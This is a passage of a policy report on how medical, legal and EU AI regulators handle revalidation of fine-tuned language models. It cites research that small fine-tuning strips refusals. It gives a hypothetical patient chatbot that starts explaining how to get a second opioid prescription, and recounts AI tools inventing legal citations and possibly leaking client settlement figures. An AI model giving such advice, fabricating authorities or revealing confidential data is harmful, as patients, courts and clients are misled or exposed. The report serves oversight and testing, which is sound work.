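A device maker that retrains its model may need to apply to the FDA again. Since that would be slow for software that changes often, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

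Vecchione summarises the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact.

A hypothetical device answers patients' questions after knee surgery, and its maker plans to fine-tune the model every three months on recent conversations. The plan allows the maker to release a new version if accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions falls by no more than 1 percentage point and the model still sends at least 98% of simulated emergencies to a doctor. After the second round of training, accuracy has risen and the emergency results have not worsened. But the model now explains how to get a second opioid prescription from another clinic, a request it used to refuse. Because the model meets both of the plan's conditions, the maker releases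 it.

The plan included no test for the loss because nobody had listed it as a risk. The FDA's reviewers might also have missed it in an ordinary application, since they would have looked mainly at the evidence the maker chose to send. But under the plan the omission lasts longer, because the maker will repeat the same incomplete tests every three months.

A good plan could require every later version to pass tests on 500 harmful requests and a set of harmless but alarming ones, with pass marks that the maker sets before it sees any results. The plan's impact assessment is the natural place to discuss a loss of refusals, which is hard to call unforeseeable given the published evidence of safety drift in medical models. The plan should also require a comparison with the version the FDA originally authorised, so that small losses don't build up from one version to the next.

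A plan works less well when someone other than the maker changes the device, such as an outside developer who updates or withdraws the model it uses. Tests chosen for the old model may not suit the new one. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such updates. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering controls that range from only documenting the change in the maker's own quality system to getting the FDA's authorisation first.

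The FDA's approach to revalidation doesn't apply to the hospital's scribe, but it is still firmer than anything in the American banking guidance. The FDA treats retraining as a change to the product, and a maker with an authorised plan has to run the tests it promised.

### The FDA's proposed tests for generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024. According to an FDA summary prepared for the committee's next meeting a year later, it recognised that oversight had to suit devices that change more often and rely on foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt. These models may not be devices themselves, and their developers intend to change them rapidly.

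The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, discusses these problems but proposes no policy and creates no duties. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA cites two studies that call generative AI too "broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current system. Both studies recommend assessing it more like doctors, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic reassessment.

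Under one principle in the paper, the maker would have to test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, so it could not simply cite the foundation model developer's safety tests. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, concludes that benchmark results for the foundation model alone would be unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent, since instructions, retrieval and filters also shape the device's answers.

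The FDA also suggests ten elements to test, from which makers can choose those that suit their device. Several go well beyond medical accuracy. The table lists the elements, as Innolitics summarises them, alongside behaviour that fine-tuning can change.

| Behaviour that fine-tuning can change | Coverage in the FDA's suggested tests |
|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Partial: testers use adversarial prompts and emotional manipulation to push the device outside its scope |
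| Over-refusal | Covered: it counts as a failure |
| Answers late in a conversation | Covered: testers look for drift over several turns |
| Confident but wrong answers | Covered: false confidence about contested or outdated information is a safety failure |
| Answers in other languages | Partial: the elements mention dialects and accents |
| Harmful advice on unrelated subjects | No separate element |
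| Answers to questions that resemble the training data | No separate element; tests with paraphrased questions come closest |

Of these regulators, the FDA gives the clearest support for testing outside the intended task. It has a practical reason to ask for such testing, because a patient can type anything into a device that accepts free text. It also recognises some of the scoring problems, including the risk that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data. In its view, the people who judge answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, and it would apply the same standard to a judge model.

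The proposals do not include a comparison with the starting model. Test results from before authorisation would serve as the baseline for later tests, so the maker could compare the device before and after each retraining. It would have no such comparison for the first round of fine-tuning, because the device would already contain the fine-tuned model when the baseline was set.

A second idea in the paper could help fill this gap. A foundation model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model, which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. Innolitics reports that the file might cover known failures in healthcare, safeguards and a commitment to announce updates. If it also contained results on named safety tests, a device maker could run the same tests and report how the results changed. The FDA notes, however, that developers have "limited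 incentive to disclose" such information.

### Less testing before release, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Wilson Sonsini describes three ways a maker could monitor its device: rerunning its benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for changes in performance as patients or data change.

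Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it says, continues as long as people use the device and can find failures that no earlier study would have predicted. Innolitics sells the engineering work that such monitoring requires, but the argument has some merit, particularly for software that changes every few months.

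The case for accepting uncertainty before release is weaker for a loss of refusals. Giving a few hundred prompts to both models can reveal that loss before any patient has used the device, whereas monitoring would find it slowly. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful request and clinicians read 200 conversations a month, they would see such a request about once every five months. Accepting uncertainty makes sense for questions that only real use can answer, such as whether patients follow the advice, but it would be a poor reason to skip such a small test.

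It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. The FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. The American Hospital Association sees gaps in the monitoring of devices after release, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The weights of many language models in service stay fixed until someone trains them again, although the association describes AI tools as "continually updating" to become more accurate. A hospital using a model with fixed weights needs to know the date of each training round so that it can test the model before and after.

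The FDA had also sought advice on measuring real-world performance in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. By the time comments on the newer paper closed in October 2026, the agency had received over 500 submissions with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. Arnold & Porter adds that some of the ideas might need new legislation.

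### Britain's medicines regulator

Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which gathered 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. People who answer such a call have an interest in the subject, so the figure does not measure dissatisfaction among clinicians or patients in general.

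The MHRA published the commission's recommendations in September 2026 as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Two matter most for fine-tuned models. According to HTN, the commission wants a clear way for makers to plan changes and have them authorised in advance, much like the American plans. It also proposes staged authorisation, in which suitable hospitals would use a product under extra controls while its maker gathered the evidence for full approval. Other recommendations include more regular reports on how AI devices perform.

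These are recommendations to the regulator and the government, which has yet to respond. If the MHRA adopts advance approval, it will face the same difficulty as the FDA, because a plan can require only the tests that somebody thought to include. The MHRA is also working on ways to rely on FDA approvals, so it might not check for side effects that the FDA's process missed.

Britain and the United States draw the line around medical devices differently. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, NHS England advised hospitals that a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably qualify as a medical device. An American hospital could treat a similar scribe as administrative software. A supplier that sells in both countries might therefore have British test results that its American customers could ask to see.

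### Guidance for hospitals

When an AI product is not a medical device, the hospital may be the only organisation that checks it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals assess risk and bias, monitor the quality of AI tools in use and report safety events confidentially.

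The guidance is broad enough to cover a fine-tuned scribe, which makes it useful where the FDA's rules don't apply. But its recommendation to monitor quality doesn't include asking what a supplier trained the model on, or comparing it with the starting model. A hospital could follow the advice carefully by checking notes for accuracy each month and never test how the scribe responds to a harmful request. Accreditors could make the guidance more effective by asking hospitals for one document per fine-tuned product, showing the supplier's safety results from before and after fine-tuning.

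### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is trying a form of oversight that loosens as evidence accumulates. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

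The first stage is good at catching common errors before they reach anyone. If the AI made the wrong choice for one patient in 20, a physician who recognised every mistake would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If it erred once in 200 patients, the chance would be only 39%. The chance would rise to 92% by the 500th patient, but from the 101st onwards the physician may find the error after the patient has started using the cream.

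After that, detection depends on the size of the weekly sample. With 20 cases a week, an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would take an average of about a year to appear. All these figures apply only if the physician is attentive.

The review also concentrates on prescriptions, which are the AI's intended task. A physician may not notice that the AI failed to ask about pregnancy if the record contains only the patient's answers. Routine acne cases also wouldn't show whether the AI gives dangerous advice about another illness, or whether a determined user can persuade it to do something it should refuse. The short list of treatments offers better protection against some of these failures. If ordinary software enforces the list, fine-tuning cannot make the AI prescribe an opioid.

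The greatest weakness of a scheme like this is that oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, even though the model may change in the meantime. Suppose a company fine-tuned its AI again after the 600th patient. Unless the state restarted the count, the new model would begin with only a weekly sample, based on 500 decisions made by the old one. A state could require a return to the first stage after any retraining or change of starting model. It could also have testers pose as patients at each stage, including a few who ask for things the AI should refuse.

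## What courts and legal regulators say about testing

A law firm can usually start using a fine-tuned model without a regulator's approval. The FDA authorises medical devices before sale, and bank examiners can ask how a bank validates its models, but legal regulators mostly oversee lawyers rather than their tools. They decide who may practise and discipline lawyers whose work falls short, whatever tool produced it.

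It is easier to tell which models the rules cover in law than in finance or health, because they apply to any model a lawyer uses. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. In August 2026 it issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, reminding them that they are accountable for all their work, including any prepared with AI.

English law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, so companies outside the legal profession can offer other legal services. Rose (2026) reported in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that the British government had presented four businesses as examples of AI improving access to justice, and that three of them were unregulated. An unregulated company could fine-tune a model on tenancy disputes and offer it to tenants without any legal regulator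 reviewing it.

### What lawyers' duties imply for a fine-tuned model

In the United States, each state sets its own rules for lawyers, mostly based on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how those rules apply to generative AI, and many states have since published their own opinions. NetForLawyers (2026), which keeps a list of them, identifies competence, confidentiality and supervision as common themes. These opinions generally apply existing duties to AI. Alabama's, for example, creates no new obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

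Competence requires a lawyer to reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do. For a fine-tuned model, that should include knowing that someone has changed it since its developer tested it. But Texas asks only for "basic technological competence", as NetForLawyers reports, and the Illinois ARDC, which investigates complaints against the state's lawyers, does not expect them to become experts in AI. A lawyer who had never heard of safety drift would probably meet either standard.

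Opinion 512 includes something close to a validation test. A lawyer using a tool to summarise many contracts may not need to check every summary if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This check is sensible, but it tests only the intended task. The result also applies only to the version tested, so a firm that retrains its model should check a new sample before relying on the model again.

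The lawyers who run a firm are responsible for supervision. Under Opinion 512 they must set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance is mainly about supervising people, but some of it also works well for models. For routine, low-risk work, a supervisor may need to see only a small sample, which should include work that the junior did not ask them to look at. A firm could sample a model's answers in the same way, instead of reading only those that a lawyer has queried. The SRA also expects supervisors to check more of the work of trainees than of experienced staff, and a newly retrained model is like a trainee in having no track record.

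Regulators are more cautious about agents. California's 2026 guidance covers systems that can prepare pleadings or handle client intake without continuous prompting, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, told them to approach agentic AI with "absolute caution", according to Taddia (2026) in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*. This caution fits the finding by Hahm and colleagues that harmless training can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful tasks, although neither regulator appears to have been thinking of fine-tuning.

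Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour, which means they must not mislead it. In cases about AI, courts have enforced this duty more visibly than any other, nearly always because someone cited a case that does not exist.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge found that they had consciously avoided checking and then misled the court, and imposed a $5,000 penalty. In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court held that referring a lawyer to their regulator would probably be appropriate if they put false citations before a court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority takes the view that relying on AI would be no defence.

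Penalties have since grown. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a US appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Rose (2026) reported in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that an English disciplinary tribunal had struck off a foreign lawyer who used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations in his own defence.

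Research tools sold to lawyers can also make these errors. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the lawyer used one such tool, CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found legal research tools using retrieval invented or misstated material 17% to 33% of the time.

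Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of these cases. It rose from about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). New cases seem to be getting less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the slowdown to better models and tools, and does not consider invented citations a major problem.

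The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds older cases as he finds them. Vaquill recorded a total of 2,184 on October 10, so the list grew by 150 in about six weeks. That is more than the count for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier periods. The figures also don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many false citations go unnoticed.

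Readers can't tell from the database whether fine-tuning makes invented citations more common. Vaquill counted 587 American cases involving lawyers, and in 466 of them the AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A court that wants to discipline a lawyer has little reason to find out how the software was trained.

### What a citation check cannot find

Courts and regulators have mainly told lawyers to check their citations. UNC Law Library reports that one US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is a good rule, but a model's output can pass such a check and still do serious harm.

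*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several errors that are harder to spot than a fake case. AI can cite a real case for a point the case does not support, or rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside. When Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The first four rows of the table are based on Hicks, and the last two add side effects that could come from a law firm's training data.

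| Error | Found by looking up the citation? | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes | A search of court records |
| Real case that does not support the point | No | Reading the case |
| Case since overturned | No | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Needless concession | No | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |
| One-sided advice | No | The same question asked on behalf of each side |
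| Another client's material | No | A test for memorised facts |

Even a lawyer who knows the rules can treat the check as a formality. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

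Fine-tuning could plausibly make a model's advice one-sided at any firm that usually acts for the same sort of client. Suppose a firm trains a model on 6,000 memos written for landlords. Each memo is accurate and properly looks for arguments that help the landlord. When the firm uses the model to advise a tenant, it may explain the landlord's rights well but mention the tenant's defences briefly or not at all, even if every statute and case it cites is real.

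The firm could test for this with 100 sets of facts, each written twice, once with the landlord as the client and once with the tenant. Lawyers would list the main arguments for each side, then count how many the starting model and the fine-tuned model find. If the starting model finds 70% of the arguments for both sides, and the fine-tuned model finds 85% for landlords and 55% for tenants, the average is still 70%, so a test that reported only the average would miss the change.

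### Client files as training data

A law firm's old files are attractive training data because they show how its lawyers work, but they also contain a lot of confidential information. Lawyers must keep the affairs of both former and current clients confidential, so an old file is not free to use just because of its age.

The rules are most specific about client data. In its warning notice, the SRA tells firms not to use client data for model training unless that use is appropriate and explicitly authorised, and not to keep the data longer than necessary. In Opinion 512, the ABA requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and it does not accept a standard clause in the engagement letter as consent. The ABA is concerned that the tool could reveal one client's information during work for another, even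 if only lawyers at the same firm use it.

That concern applies to fine-tuning on client files. A model trained on personal details can repeat them where they are irrelevant, as Choudhari and Singh found with booking-support messages. A law firm's model might draft a settlement letter containing the figure that another client had privately been willing to accept, and the lawyer might not recognise the figure as a leak.

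Retrieval gives a firm more control than training a model on client files. Before the software fetches a document, it can check whether the lawyer asking is allowed to see that client's files. Firms need this check because they often act for competing companies and bar the lawyers on one matter from seeing the other. Training puts the information into weights that every user shares, so the same check is no longer possible. Deleting a document doesn't remove what the model learned from it. If a client withdraws consent, the firm may have to retrain the model without that client's files and repeat its tests.

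A firm could get around this by using LoRA to train a separate set of small matrices for each client. The software would load each set only for lawyers working for that client. Information could then leak between clients through the weights only if the software loaded the wrong set, and the firm could delete one client's set without changing the others. But each set would be trained on far fewer examples, and the firm would have many models to test.

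A firm that trains on pooled files can measure memorisation by planting invented facts, which security researchers call canaries. Suppose it adds 20 fictitious matters to the training data, each with a settlement figure picked at random from 1,000 possible amounts. After training, it gives the model the opening of each matter and ranks the 1,000 amounts by the probability the model assigns to them. A model that had memorised nothing would rank the planted amount in the top 10 about 1% of the time, or for 0.2 of the 20 matters on average. If the planted amount were in the top 10 for eight matters, the model would clearly have memorised client-specific details. A result near 1% would be less conclusive, because real facts often appear in many documents, and repetition makes them easier to memorise.

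Removing names before training reduces the risk of a leak but does not eliminate it, and the consequences can be permanent. The SRA warns that entering client information into public AI tools may waive legal professional privilege, which lets a client keep communications with a lawyer from an opponent, and that the client may be unable to regain that privilege.

### When a regulator examines the system

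Regulators sometimes look at the technology when a firm is built on it. In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. Garfield's founder told Legal Futures that approval took eight months and that the SRA looked at "the product, the people involved and the risks" (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

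The SRA sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The Law Gazette describes two of the limits on the system as conditions of approval: it must not propose case law, and it must get the client's approval for every step. The firm planned to oversee claims more closely just after launch, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

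The ban on case law is the most reliable of these safeguards, at least if separate software blocks citations. If the ban depends on the model refusing to suggest cases, further training could weaken it. Client approval protects better against unwanted actions than against bad advice, because a shopkeeper chasing a debt may not know that a claim leaves out interest or names the wrong company. The SRA's announcement does not describe any set of test prompts or any duty to seek approval again if Garfield retrains or replaces its model, but it does commit the SRA to monitoring the firm closely.

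Other firms are following. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation using AI, launched in November 2026 with SRA approval, according to *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026). *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that the technology-only firm Lawfairy completed its first case for a consumer in the same month. The client was a Swiss national who wanted a UK visa.

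Some American states also allow new kinds of legal service. Arizona has licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners since 2021 and requires each to have a lawyer responsible for compliance. Utah's Supreme Court opened a trial scheme in 2020 that lets approved businesses offer services the usual rules would forbid, including some provided by software. Utah looks for three kinds of harm to customers: a wrong legal result, a failure to use their legal rights, and the purchase of an unnecessary service. One-sided advice could show up in such data, but the disclosure of another client's settlement figure probably would not, because the customer who received it might have no complaint.

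### Retesting and tests outside the task

None of the duties described above includes a timetable for revalidation. The SRA sets the standards that firms must meet and lets them decide how to meet them. Its warning notice does not mention fine-tuning a model, testing it before use or retesting it after a change. Firms must still have effective systems for managing risk and be able to justify their decisions, but they have to work out for themselves that retraining is a risk.

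Courts and legal regulators say even less about testing outside the intended task. The Bar Standards Board (2026) advises barristers to evaluate the risks, benefits and costs of new technology before using it. That could include looking for side effects, but barristers could easily read the advice as being about accuracy and confidentiality. No legal regulator discussed here asks for a comparison with the starting model or for tests that include harmful requests.

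If only a firm's own lawyers can use a model, it is less dangerous for it to stop refusing harmful requests than it would be in a bank's public app, because the users are few and can lose their licences for misconduct. For these firms, leaks of information between clients and one-sided advice deserve more attention than requests about malware. A law firm that offers a chatbot to the public has the same problem as the bank, and its users may also want help hiding assets from a spouse or inventing evidence.

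A complaint may prompt a regulator to ask about testing. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), guest writer Eleonora Dimitrova predicts that the SRA will then ask why the firm chose the system and what risks it identified beforehand, and will give little credit for having checked individual outputs. This is one commentator's forecast, and the SRA's own notice puts considerable weight on checking. If she is right, though, a firm would need records from before the problem arose. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the New Law Journal, and its investigations concern inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality.

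## Who is responsible for a modified model, and what rules could require

A law firm may receive a complaint about an AI product whose supplier fine-tuned another company's model. The firm, the supplier and the original model's developer can each argue that someone else should have found the side effect. The developer tested the original model but never saw the supplier's data. The supplier had both versions and could have compared them. The law firm knows what its lawyers ask, but may not know that anyone changed the model.

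Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that responsibility is hard to assign because original developers cannot predict every modification, and firms that modify a model may know too little about how it was made to recognise the risks they create. Lawmakers could put duties on the firms that modify models, or require original developers to guard against harmful modifications, for example by restricting which ones customers can make. Alternatively, lawmakers could add no new rules, but clarify who is liable for harm and publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now and expect duties on original developers to be necessary. They would add duties on modifiers only where those firms could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

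Placing duties on the original developer suits hosted fine-tuning services, where the developer can screen the data and test the result. It does much less when a bank downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, because the developer cannot see or stop the training. Only the bank has the original model, the fine-tuned model and its own data, so a duty to compare the two models would have to fall on the bank.

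### When a modifier becomes responsible for the model

The EU's AI Act deals with modified models more directly than the financial, health and legal guidance does. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that firms adapt, and another for AI systems, the products built on them. Both put most duties on the "provider", and a firm that fine-tunes a model can become one.

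Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this only in "exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that firms making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

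The invented bank can check its position with a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose the developer trained the bank's 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the bank's 5,000 examples average 500 tokens and the model goes through them three times, it trains on 7.5 million tokens:

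6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁷

The bank's computing is therefore about 670,000 times below the threshold. The bank would need more than 3 billion customer enquiries to reach it. If the bank neither knew nor could estimate how much computing the developer had used, a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ would apply, and the bank would still be more than 90,000 times below it.

### Why computing is a poor guide to behaviour

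The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the test compares only the amounts of text, regardless of what the model learns from it. The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat large and small models equally.

A small amount of training can do a lot of damage. Henderson and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed many of its safeguards. The amount of computing used is only a rough measure of how much the weights change, and even the size of that change predicts little about the damage. When Nikkumbh and colleagues applied a quarter of the fine-tuning change to Tiny Aya's weights, the share of Korean answers that the guard flagged still rose by 4.0 percentage points, although larger random changes had not raised it.

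A lower threshold would not solve this. The bank's training took one two-millionth of the computing used to train the original model, so even a threshold of one millionth would exclude it. The same threshold would include a firm that trained on three times as much data, even if its model still refused everything it had refused before. Measuring capabilities would not work either, since Hawkins and colleagues found that safety drift did not track general ability.

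The Commission's threshold mainly determines who must write documentation. A modifier that crosses it must document the modification and its testing, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce risks. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which firms should describe their data, but it does not identify which models need a safety test.

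The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies a possible gap for modifications below the threshold. It reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for the model's compliance, even though it did not make the change. Perhaps nobody would then update the documentation, although new data can change a model's biases and risks.

The bank may also lack documentation to start from, because developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to draw up the technical documentation, including test results, that other providers must keep. A downloadable model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence requires very large users to get separate permission. When a model is fine-tuned through a hosted service, it can be unclear who counts as the modifier. The European Commission would decide case by case, based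 partly on who controls the weights.

### High-risk uses and their dates

The rules for an AI system depend on what a firm uses it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among its examples of high-risk uses. The table shows how the Act applies to some likely uses of fine-tuned models.

| Use | High-risk? | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
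| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, under an exception to the credit rule | – |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Prioritising patients for emergency care | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Acting as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
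| Helping a judge interpret facts or apply the law | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Helping a law firm with research | No | – |
| Answering bank customers' enquiries | No | – |

These dates, confirmed by the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline in October 2026, are later than the original ones. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The Council of the EU gave the law final approval on June 29, according to the law firm Garrigues, and it came into force on July 27, according to Cooley. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It also did not cover chatbot disclosure, so banks have had to tell customers about their chatbots since August 2026, according to Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

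A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and meet requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The duty to consider misuse supports testing outside the intended task, because some users can be expected to make harmful requests. But that duty does not cover the bank's customer assistant, even though harmful requests are more likely there than in a credit-scoring tool that only staff can use.

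Even without further training, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the assistant's weights to score loan applicants, because that would change the system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a less clear case, in which staff start using a general assistant to compare job candidates. Loan officers could gradually start using the bank's assistant to compare loan applicants in the same way, without anyone at the bank deciding to build a credit-scoring system.

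The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, so a bank might argue that a model that summarises loan files is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address such questions. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write in *AI Act Update* (2026) that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

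### What counts as a substantial modification

A lender might buy a high-risk credit-scoring system and fine-tune it on its own loan files. If the fine-tuning counts as a "substantial modification", the lender becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under the wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a firm can also become the provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.

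A change is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list fine-tuning on different data among the changes that can alter a system's risks, though this would not make every fine-tuning run substantial. In one of his examples, a retailer periodically retrains a recruitment tool on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It remains unclear whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification.

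The lender needs to know whether fine-tuning affected compliance, which it can learn only by testing, before it can tell whether it needs a new assessment. EU product guidance also lets a maker skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. That works for a machine with a new motor, but after fine-tuning nobody knows which aspects were unaffected without testing them.

Changes planned in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider can reduce later work by describing its future training broadly at the start. This resembles the FDA's advance plans for medical devices, and it has the same weakness if the plan does not test whether the model still refuses requests it refused before the training.

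Even a planned change to one product can cause problems in another. In Schnurr's hospital example, a supplier updates a model that estimates the risks of surgery, and the update makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A ward alarm from a different supplier sets its sensitivity using those estimates. The alarm may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it and neither product has had a substantial modification.

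When a modifier becomes the provider, the original provider must give it the information and technical access it needs for the new assessment. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out changes that would make its system high-risk. The Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

The transition rules could discourage firms from updating older systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. A system loses this grace period if its design changes significantly, which the Act treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. A lender with a credit model in service before December 2027 might therefore avoid retraining it, even to fix a known fault.

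### What rules could require

#### A comparison before and after fine-tuning

Several researchers have called for tests of fine-tuned models, though not for this exact legal duty. Khan and colleagues want models explicitly re-evaluated in the setting where people will use them. Seth and colleagues, who released the *SafeTune* testing library, argue that developers should measure drift in each deployed model instead of inferring it from the subject the model was trained on. Nakao and Takemoto want safety evaluation to be mandatory in developing medical models.

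Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model would show damage that good task results hide. When Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya to summarise news, it got better at the task, but the share of its Korean answers that the guard flagged rose by 4.5 percentage points.

Comparing a model once before and after fine-tuning takes little work, but a precise comparison may take much more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* calls for repeating the training runs and testing under various settings available to users. With five runs and four temperatures, 2,500 prompts would produce 50,000 answers to score, before any tests of the starting model.

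The most serious objection is that firms would choose tests their models pass. Benchmarks often give conflicting results, so a bank could probably find one that showed an improvement. A rule could reduce this problem by making firms name their tests before training and keep every result.

#### Revalidation after every change to the weights

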